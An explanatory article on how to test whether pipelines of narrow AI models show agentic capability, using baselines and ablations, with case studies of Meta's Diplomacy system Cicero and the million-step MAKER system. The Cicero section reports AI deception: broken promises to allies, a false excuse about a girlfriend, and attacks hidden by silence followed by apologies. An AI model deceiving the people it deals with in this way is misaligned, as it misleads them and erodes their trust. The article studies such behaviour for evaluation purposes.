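# How to detect agentic capability in systems built from narrow AI models

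## What is being detected, and what it must be compared with

Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal through many actions that depend on one another. It includes planning, recovering from errors and acquiring resources such as money, computing time or access to accounts. Developers now often build artificial intelligence (AI) systems by combining language models, which produce text, including code and commands, with search engines, databases and ordinary software. Such a system may plan over many steps even when none of its parts can do so alone. Testers can miss this capability if they examine only the parts, but if they examine only the whole system, they can credit the combination with something one of its models could have done alone.

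### An invented pipeline

Suppose a small company wants reports on questions such as which of its suppliers raised prices faster than inflation last year. An engineer builds a system from four components, which are parts that a tester can test separately. The planner, a language model, turns the request into a list of steps. The searcher, also a language model, turns a step into queries and returns the relevant passages. The code writer, a third model, turns the description of a calculation into a program. The checker, which contains no model, runs tests on each step's output and returns pass or fail. The system is a pipeline because the outputs of some components become the inputs of others.

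The models only output text. They interact with the world through tools, in this case a search engine and a machine that runs code. The scaffold, which many writers call a "harness", is the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and decides when it acts. The orchestrator is the component that divides the task and decides what each of the others does. The planner is the orchestrator if its list determines which component acts next. If the engineer hard-coded the order (search, write, check), the scaffold is the orchestrator, and much of the planning came from the engineer.

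Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, write the unit that any test result describes as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. H takes in prompts, memory, planners, verifiers, retry rules and the handling of passwords and other credentials. E fixes what the system can observe, which actions are open to it and what follows from them. U supplies the objective, and may stay on hand to approve a step or take over. People who feel the effects without having delegated anything stand outside the formula. The point of the notation is that a change in any term can change the result: as Zhu and Cai note, a different set of commands can alter what a system achieves while the model's weights stay the same.

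The formula has one M, but the company's pipeline has three models. Zhu and Cai list planners under H, so the company's planner could reasonably belong under either M or H. Unless a tester specifies which models are under test and which count as equipment, "the model scored 70%" has no definite meaning.

In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of legal definitions of agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) give M even less weight. They consider a leading model that only generates text to have no agency, but an older, smaller model to be highly agentic if it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database. This is a sound warning about permissions, but it describes how a system is built. A weak model in a loop may take many actions and accomplish nothing, so evaluators still need to test whether it can reach a goal.

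A model-level evaluation tests one model, usually with a standard scaffold, and attributes the result to that model. One example is giving the code writer a thousand programming exercises. A system-level evaluation tests the assembled system with the tools, permissions and budget it will have in use. The most demanding version is an end-to-end test, in which the system must do the whole task without help between steps.

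### Three meanings of "narrow"

A chess engine is narrow because its developers made it for one task, and no prompt will get it to compare suppliers. The company's code writer is narrow because it is prompted to write code and the scaffold discards anything else, but the underlying model is general and could probably plan or search as well. A small general model with no such restrictions attempts the whole report but fails because it loses track after a few steps.

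The term "narrow model" fits the chess engine and the code writer, which each do one kind of task, by training or by role. Whether a model is narrow by training or by role determines what a test of the parts can establish. If a pipeline of chess engines and image classifiers can plan, the planning must come from the scaffold or from the way the parts interact. In a pipeline of general models confined to narrow roles, one model may have been planning within its own step all along, and a test limited to its assigned role would not have revealed it. The small general model is better called weak than narrow. Weakness depends on the task and the date, since the next version of the same model may manage the report alone.

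### Planning, following a plan, and tendency

A system can carry out a long series of actions without planning any of them. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes executing a policy, which maps observations to actions, from generating one. His example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in a declared state. When the observed state differs from the declared one, the operator applies corrective steps without supervision, but a developer wrote those steps beforehand. An agent in Foster's sense composes a course of action while it runs, using a goal, its observations, its memory and the available capabilities.

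Foster admits that machine learning makes this distinction less clear, since a trained language model is itself a fixed function. His criterion is that no designer had to model the task or list the relevant behaviours in advance. This suggests testing a system with a request that its prepared steps do not fit. For example, if one supplier publishes its prices only as scanned images, a pipeline with a hard-wired order leaves a gap in the table, whereas one that plans adds a step to read the images. A log of fifty completed actions would not be enough to distinguish the two pipelines.

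Capability also differs from tendency. A system may be able to open and pay for an account with a cloud provider, yet never do so unless instructed. Evaluators measure the capability by giving the instruction and trying to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They measure the tendency by setting a task that extra computing would make easier and leaving the system able to open an account, but not mentioning that option. If the system does not open one in this test, that is not evidence that it cannot. Zhu and Cai stress that a single completed run shows that something is feasible, but not how often it will work.

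### Four baselines

The claim that no component shows a capability compares the system with its components, so it depends on which components somebody tested, with what tools and at what cost. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system much like the company's. Agent A delegates the search for news and corporate filings to Agent B, Agent C extracts figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse trends, and A writes the summary. The paper concludes that the whole system has a capability for financial analysis that no single agent holds, but it stipulates this as an illustration and does not test it. If D is a general model, it might be able to do the whole analysis alone once somebody gave it a search engine, and the claim would then be false.

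A baseline is the result a tester compares the system with. The gain from composition, which researchers who study teams of agents often call "synergy", is the amount by which the system exceeds a stated baseline. Suppose, in an invented example, that the company's pipeline completes 90 of 100 requests, each of which takes ten steps. Depending on the baseline, the gain could range from 40 percentage points to less than zero.

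| Baseline | Baseline result | Gain of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Best component alone, with the same tools | 50% | +40 points |
| Best of four independent attempts, at equal cost | 94% | −4 points |
| Prediction from the success rates of the steps | 60% | +30 points |
| Checker replaced by one that passes everything | 62% | +28 points |
| Planner replaced by a fixed list of steps | 88% | +2 points |

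The assembly must be compared with its **best component alone**. The tester gives the whole request to each model in turn, with all the tools and a simple loop that lets it act repeatedly. The code writer's model does best, at 50%. Careless elicitation inflates the assembly's measured gain, because the lone model then fails requests it could have completed with a better prompt.

**The best of k independent attempts at equal cost.** One run of the pipeline costs as much as four runs of the code writer's model, so a fair comparison gives that model four attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 0.94 for p = 0.5 and k = 4. The company would do slightly better without its pipeline. This assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with a test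 suite and hard for an essay. Where no checker exists, the system can vote between repeated attempts, as MAKER did in a million-step task. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always solves half of the requests and never solves the other half, four attempts still yield 50%, so it is safer to run the attempts than to rely on the formula.

Published results often lack this baseline. Zhu and Cai cite equal-compute comparisons that cast doubt on some of the gains reported for groups of agents. Those gains may be due more to extra compute than to how the agents are organised.

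A system's measured success rate must be compared with the rate that its components' own success rates predict. If every step in a chain must succeed and steps fail independently, the predicted rate is the product of the step rates. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a measured rate of 90% needs explaining.

The surplus could be luck, since a system with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in at least nine of ten runs about one time in twenty, though it would almost never succeed in ninety of a hundred. It could also come from error recovery. For the chain to reach 90%, each step must succeed about 98.95% of the time, the tenth root of 0.9. If the checker catches a share c of the failed steps and the scaffold allows one retry, the success rate per step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95, which reaches the required level at c ≈ 0.83. A checker that catches five failures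 in six would therefore account for the entire surplus. This recovery is a real part of agentic capability, but it comes from a test program and a retry rule of a few lines.

A more mundane possibility is that failures cluster. If every step fails on the same one request in twenty and succeeds on the other nineteen, each step scores 95% and so does the whole chain. Even without recovery, ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time can produce a chain that succeeds anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. The 60% prediction assumes that failures are independent and that the system doesn't recover from them, so a tester who finds 90% has so far learned only that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. The prediction can also be too high, because step tests usually supply clean inputs, whereas each component in a pipeline receives whatever the previous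 one produced.

The system can be compared with a version in which a trivial component replaces one of its own. Removing or replacing a component to see how much the result depends on it is called an ablation. When the company's engineer swaps the checker for one that passes everything, the rate falls to 62%. This shows that the system was recovering from failures, because the swap would have made little difference if the failures had merely clustered. When the engineer swaps the planner for a fixed list of steps, the rate changes by only two points, which is within chance for a hundred requests. On these requests, the pipeline was following a plan that anyone could have written down. An observer who knew only the 90% rate might well have reported that the system plans.

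Ablating one part at a time can also make two parts each look dispensable when the system needs at least one of them. For example, if the code writer tests its own programs before handing them over, removing either those tests or the checker does little harm, but removing both ruins the system's performance.

### Where the question came from

Much early work on AI safety assumed a single powerful agent with a single goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI might instead take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a bounded task, including some that coordinate others. His main example is a translation system, which can draw on broad knowledge of the world, from history to chemistry, and still only turn one text into another. He expected developers to achieve broad competence by combining such systems, as a self-driving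 car with a conversational interface combines vision, planning and speech recognition. Some of the resulting products would be agents, but general intelligence would not require any single system to be general.

Drexler did not think the arrangement was safe by construction. He warned that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and saw no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He called for research on how to design stable and transparent assemblies, and on the characteristics of systems in which such behaviour could emerge.

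The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that the coordinator would closely resemble the general agent the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. To direct many other services through a long and unfamiliar project, it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to keep an objective in view throughout. One possible answer is that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. The question is then whether such an assembly can compete with a single system that learned the whole job, and Drexler acknowledges the criticism that structured systems may cost more to develop. One general language model can now fill most of the service roles, so services are often narrow only in the role they are given, whereas Drexler pictured specialised systems.

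In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives reasons to expect that bounded services will not stay bounded. The essay uses Holden Karnofsky's distinction between a tool, which calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent, which calculates the best action and executes it. In the company's pipeline, the difference could be one added line that sends an order to the cheapest supplier. Gwern argues on economic grounds that people who approve each action slow the system down. If human review takes half of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast, and the pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the AI improves. Gwern also argues that a system will learn and infer better if it can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult outside resources. Finally, Gwern gives a short proof that agents can do no worse than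 tools, provided they have enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can always decline to act, which makes tools a special case of agents.

Against this, Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, observed that developers had spent the vast majority of their computing resources on training models to continue text. He argued that this produced a generic problem-solver that can lend its intelligence to an agent without being one. His objection casts doubt on whether the intelligence comes from agency, but does not refute Gwern's economic argument. It also assumes that training a model to predict does not give it goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, doubt that this is true of current models, because learning to imitate human text plausibly means learning to imitate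 human drives, and later training that rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators makes the problem worse. They propose a predictor whose training ignores the consequences of its predictions, with any agency placed in explicit scaffold code that people can audit. Their safety argument covers only the predictor. They state that it does not prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system, so the whole system would still need testing even if the predictor were proved safe.

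In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues hypothesized that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass work to whichever of them has the right skill or tool. They use AGI to mean a system able to perform any task that humans routinely can. Their argument is largely economic. The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and shared communication protocols let those specialists find and call one another. If deploying agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse and AGI is less likely to emerge this way. Most importantly for detection, they suggest that the transition could be sudden, because a better orchestrator could give a network new capabilities without any change to its agents.

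The rival view is that a single model, made large enough, will reach general capability before a network of narrow models does. *Position* (2026), a paper that favors agentic systems, calls this view a dogma, but recent progress has tended to support it. Tomašev and colleagues argued that models' skills are patchy, citing the fact that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and each such advance lets one model do work that the proposed network would have divided among several. It is also unclear how much a group adds when its members are alike. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether a collective of identical language models, differing only in their prompts, becomes more intelligent as a group.

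Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. This test compares the network with its best component but doesn't limit the resources the network can use. A network could therefore pass without any division of labour, by making a thousand attempts for every one allowed to its members.

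## Cicero, a Diplomacy player built from specialised models

Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, is an early example of a pipeline of narrowly trained models. One model wrote messages to the other players, others predicted moves or estimated final scores, and a planning procedure connected them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported in the *Science* paper *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online league.

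In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. A lone attack on a defended territory usually ends in a standoff, so players need others to order armies and fleets to support it. Promises are not binding. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright. In Meta's test, games without an outright winner stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their centre count. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the score each.

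### From predicted moves to messages

A program can learn chess by playing against itself, but in Diplomacy, self-play may teach it conventions that human allies don't share. Meta therefore started from records of human play, including 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games.

Cicero first predicted what the players would do. A model trained to imitate people used the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each plausible set of orders. Used alone, such a model was easily misled by messages. The paper's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model assigns a probability of about 94% to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the model now assigns 85% to Belgium. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after a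 real agreement.

The planning procedure, called piKL, corrected for this by assuming that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. On each iteration it gives a player's action a the probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the final score the player can expect after a, and λ sets how closely the player sticks to human habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people defend a border 90% of the time, for an expected score of 14%, and attack 10% of the time, for an expected score of 20%. With λ = 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 12%. With λ = 0.01, it rises to 98%. Cicero used a mixture of values, since it did not know how calculating its opponents were.

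The expected scores came from a value model, which Meta trained through self-play without messages, with a similar pull towards human habits. The planner looked only one turn ahead and relied on the value model for the rest of the game. Cicero ran the procedure for itself and each other player in turn, combined the predictions, and chose the orders that maximised

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

where u(a) is its own expected score. The second term gave it a slight preference for orders that fitted its conversations.

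A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages. Meta had trained it first on internet text and then on the Diplomacy messages, each labelled with an "intent", meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would probably give if the conversation ended there. During play, the planner set the intent to the orders Cicero currently planned to give and, for the recipient, whichever plausible orders would help Cicero most. For later turns, an imitation model filled in the intent without planning.

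Several filters then discarded messages. Sixteen classifiers for detecting nonsense together rejected 53% of the candidates in the league games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A value filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's behaviour, and if eight candidates differed enough in their value to Cicero, it dropped the worst three. The engineers had fixed the order of these steps, so the scaffold was the orchestrator. In later systems such as ToolOrchestra and Fugu, a trained model directs the others instead.

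### Forty games in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games against 82 people on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the other six players share the rest. Cicero finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player who ranked first in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

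Meta did not tell the players in these games that they faced a program. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. This time nobody wrote during a game that they suspected a program, though Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

### Removing parts of the system

The league compared Cicero with people. Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games to compare it with its own components. In each game, one version of the system faced six copies of a single opponent, either Cicero or an "imitation agent" that copied human moves and messages without planning. Every version below is an ablation except the one in the first row.

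| Version tested | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| No messages sent or read | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Messages not tied to plans, all filters off | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Imitation agent (no planner) | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against the imitation agents, the planner without language scores 10.8%, and the language and prediction models without the planner score 14.3%. Combining them raises the score to 32.0%, almost 18 points above the better of the two. Against six copies of Cicero, removing language lowers the score by about 4 points and removing the planner lowers it by about 10, so planning matters more than language when the opposition is strong.

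The fourth row shows how an ablation can mislead. Cutting the link between messages and plans, and switching off the filters, slightly improved the score against imitation agents. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the number of messages. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually are friendly, so the imitation agents cooperated with whoever wrote to them most. A setting that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%, almost regardless of what the messages said. People are less likely to overlook nonsensical messages. An ablation's result may not carry over to another environment, which in Diplomacy includes the other players. A tester who relied on these simulations would have removed filters that Meta considered critical for playing with people.

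### How much the conversation contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its communication. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three players could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best of these conditions yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. Copies of Cicero evidently gain little from each other's messages, but people may respond differently.

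The researchers also ran 24 games with people, whom they told in advance that a program was taking part. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected if everyone had played equally well. Before each round of negotiation, people recorded the orders they intended to give. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if they then followed a suggestion that was not in those orders. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people 10.9%. Cicero won despite being less persuasive than its opponents, which supports the researchers' conclusion that its strength was mainly strategic.

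Meta's league data still suggest some role for conversation. Cicero took part in 2.6 coordinated moves per game, in which one player's unit supported another player's and the supported move took place. It would have taken part in 2.1 if it had kept to the orders it planned before each turn's conversations, and human players averaged 3.5. Neither group tested a silent Cicero against people who could talk to one another, which would have measured the contribution of language directly.

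### Honest messages and broken promises

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved human-level play by keeping Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues read game transcripts and, in *AI Deception* (2023), rejected both this description and a developer's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend it, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

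Both descriptions are compatible with the same design. Meta conditioned each message on the orders Cicero planned when it sent the message, but the planner recalculated those orders after every message sent or received. The term 0.003 · log τ(a) tied Cicero's orders only weakly to what it had said. If a conversation made the promised orders 100 times as likely as a betrayal, the betrayal would incur a penalty of 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. The betrayal would still rate higher if it raised Cicero's expected final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. Promises about later turns were even less binding because they relied on an imitation model's prediction. The intents also had no control over Cicero's story about a girlfriend.

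Cicero also concealed planned attacks by staying silent, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, whose account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to attack a player, the dialogue model produced candidate messages that were honest about the attack. The value filter rejected all of them because they would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, presumably because people write this after a silence, and the player often forgave it. The concealment came from combining the dialogue model with the filter, since the dialogue model's own messages about the attack were truthful.

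Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, so a system can deceive without any component planning a lie. They also call the North Sea episode premeditated, because Cicero reassured England after agreeing to the attack. Cicero's design gives some reason to doubt this, since it did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game. But it did select messages for their effect on the recipient's next orders, and that is enough to favour messages that create a useful false impression within a turn.

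Selected transcripts also don't show how often Cicero broke its commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Their detector was right in only about half the cases it flagged, and it could not detect a broken alliance unless someone had promised a particular move. Players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the share for messages from people.

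### Playing without specialised parts

A single general language model can now play the full game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold that lets one model write both the messages and the orders without training on Diplomacy. The scaffold describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, finds the nearest enemy units, keeps a private diary and retries when the model gives an invalid order. With this help, even a 24-billion-parameter model could finish whole games.

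In Duffy and colleagues' main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, although the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand attacks and condemn holding still, Devstral-Small went from three wins in ten games to nine, so some of the strategy came from the people who wrote the scaffold. The researchers did not test their models against people or Cicero. Their results show that a system can play Diplomacy without specialised components, but not that it can reach Cicero's level without them.

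In the same study, four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, as judged by two instances of GPT-4o. These rates are per promise, so they can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is per message. They do show that a system can break promises in Diplomacy without having a separate planner and message writer.

*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders in games without messages. Its average score was 23.0% against a pool of opponents that included Cicero. The comparison ran every agent without search to save time, so Cicero played without the planner that Meta's ablations had shown to be important.

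Other researchers have reused parts of Cicero or its task. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026) uses Diplomacy records to test whether language models, including two from the GPT-6 family, can model events that many actors shape at once, a task close to that of Cicero's prediction model. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for changes in a language model as it learns Diplomacy by trial and error. Its candidate behaviours include using diplomatic messages to mask aggression, which required at least two components in Cicero.

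### What separate tests would have reported

Meta did test many of the parts separately, so the comparison with whole games need not be hypothetical.

| Component | Separate test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message writer | Experts rated messages in 126 situations | 93% fitted Cicero's plan, 87% fitted the board |
| Nonsense classifiers | 362 messages labelled by experts | Caught 83% of the nonsense |
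| Filter for contradicting the plan | 1,013 labelled messages | Caught 65% of the contradictions |
| Value filter | Experts compared messages in 127 situations | Preferred accepted messages 62% of the time |
| Value model | Games without messages against six imitation agents | 55%, compared with 46% for the best model trained on human games |

These tests would have shown that Cicero could plan, because engineers had built it a planner that could play without the language model. They would not have shown how well Cicero could work with strangers who were free to refuse, and even simulated games were a poor guide to that. The tests would have been reassuring about Cicero's honesty, because the message writer nearly always stated the current plan and the value filter usually chose the better message. Cicero's silences before attacks and its apologies afterwards appeared only in whole games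 with people who remembered the previous turn.

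## MAKER, a million-step task done by single-step workers

Unlike Cicero's components, which were narrow by training, the workers in MAKER are copies of one general language model. They are narrow only in role, because each call to the model is for a single move in a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that MAKER had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks.

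The puzzle has three pegs, with the disks stacked on the first in order of size. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks, and MAKER made every one correctly. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had found that leading models working alone solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

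### Why long tasks fail

As in the invented pipeline, if errors are independent and never corrected, a model with accuracy p per step completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy, it makes its first error after 100 steps on average. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

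H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system has an even chance of success (s = 0.5) on a task of 69 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, and on a task of 693 steps if it is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, the system needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per step.

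Sinha and colleagues then measured how models carry out long tasks that need no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the formula overestimated their success. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected, and deleting the earlier turns from the prompt helped the others.

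### One call per move

MAKER's scaffold calls a new worker for every move. The worker's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold puts into the next worker's prompt. No worker receives a history of earlier mistakes, so the effect that Sinha and colleagues found cannot build up. The scaffold, a loop of fixed length, is also the orchestrator.

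Making a fresh call for each move does not by itself stop errors from compounding. Meyerson and colleagues chose OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, which got 0.22% of sampled steps wrong. At that rate, a plain chain of calls would make its first error after about 450 moves on average.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

For each move, the scaffold collects answers from separate calls until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. If p is above one half, the right answer then wins with probability

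p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. At p = 0.99, a single answer is right with odds of 99 to 1. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99, so k = 3 gives odds of about 970,000 to 1. Over a million moves that is not quite enough, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. With k = 4 it is about 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, which is why the method scales.

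At gpt-4.1-mini's measured error rate, a lead of k = 2 would give a perfect run less than 1% of the time, and k = 3 about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. The table gives the lead that six of the nine models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* would need for a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
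| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none works | none |

The costs are projected from token prices. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheapest, but its hosting service was less reliable. The reasoning model o3-mini was hardly more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini and would have cost almost three times as much.

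Voting after every move matters because the cost of finding a winner grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that produced 100 moves would get them all right only 37% of the time. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally when a model had to add many numbers in one turn. Repeating the whole task would be hopeless, because a plain chain of gpt-4.1-mini calls has about a 1 in 10^1003 chance of finishing without an error.

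A tester could have predicted MAKER's success by combining the accuracy of each step with the voting formula, although a single successful run cannot confirm a 99% success rate. Step accuracy alone predicts failure within a few hundred moves. Every worker has the same skill, so the whole gain over a chain of steps without voting comes from asking the same model the same question several times.

### Errors that repeat

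The formula holds only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and the errors of separate calls are independent. If the right answer has a probability of only 40% at some step, voting lowers its chance of being chosen to 23% with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10. One such step in a million would probably make the whole run fail.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. At the measured error rate, each run would contain about 22 errors, so this is decent evidence that most errors are random and would not recur on a second call. It is only weak evidence that no steps consistently cause errors, because the sample covers about 1% of the task and would probably miss a handful of such steps.

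On some steps of the full run, several workers did make the same mistake. On step 10,241, the workers had to move disk 2, the top disk on the third peg. Some of them read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and put disk 13 on that peg. The right answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win, even though the workers who made this wrong move recorded different positions afterwards, which split their votes between two candidates.

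MAKER's third part, "red-flagging", targets such errors. The scaffold discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process) or breaks the required format, and calls another worker. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the worker overlooked disk 1 and found three legal moves, although the strategy guarantees exactly one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit used in the early rounds. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, since few answers are that long, but it did reduce the number of steps that endanger the run, which are those where the first two votes are both wrong.

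The program that checks the format also rejects any position that does not list each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. Someone who knew the puzzle wrote this content check, so some of MAKER's reliability comes from ordinary code.

### Execution without planning

The strategy in every prompt amounts to two rules. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest disk, the worker moves disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. To follow these rules, the worker has to compare the top disks and copy out the new position correctly, but it never has to consider where the stack should end up.

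Meyerson and colleagues separate execution from "insights" (ideas, plans and strategies). They tested only execution and took the division into steps as given. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and names planning as a next step. So MAKER demonstrated one part of agentic capability, carrying out a very long series of dependent actions. People supplied the plan, and MAKER can correct errors within a step but cannot take back a move it has accepted.

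The underlying model might have been able to plan, since Meyerson and colleagues note that language models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. They also call the result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution to a problem that a single agent cannot solve. This claim holds only for models without tools. Models that fail to write out all the moves can write a short program that does so, and a single worker that could run its code could therefore have replaced the whole system. Meyerson and colleagues reply that the puzzle is only a testbed for reliability. That is reasonable, but the case for MAKER then depends on tasks that no program can do and that still break into easy steps.

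Single models have also improved at the puzzle. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of a set of Towers of Hanoi problems of increasing difficulty, and that a system of planning agents built on the same model solved 91%.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that such small roles make a system safer because a worker that handles one step is easier to confine and audit and has less opportunity to collude. This applies to the workers, but the one move a worker receives does not show what the other million are for, so an evaluator looking for a harmful plan would have to examine the strategy and the scaffold.

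### Taking the plan away

Running MAKER with five disks and an unchanged prompt would test for planning and take little compute. The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With five, a system that follows it faithfully makes 31 legal moves and builds the stack on the middle peg, which is the wrong one. A system that plans would predict this and move disk 1 in the other direction.

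An evaluator could also delete the strategy and keep everything else. Each worker would then have to find the best move from the position alone. If the success rate per step stayed above one half, voting could still complete the run correctly, and the evaluator could credit the model with finding the moves. If workers adopted different strategies, their votes would split. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses a finer version of this ablation. One arm withholds all hints about the problem, and another adds a worked example from a different problem. A gain in the second arm would show that the model benefits from seeing what a solution looks like, even without being given the answer.

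A system might also write a plan and then ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares three conditions with the same model and available actions: no declared plan, a plan that the model writes but nothing enforces, and a declared type of plan that determines which step the scaffold runs next. If a system succeeds only in the last condition, it depends on the scaffold to keep to the plan.

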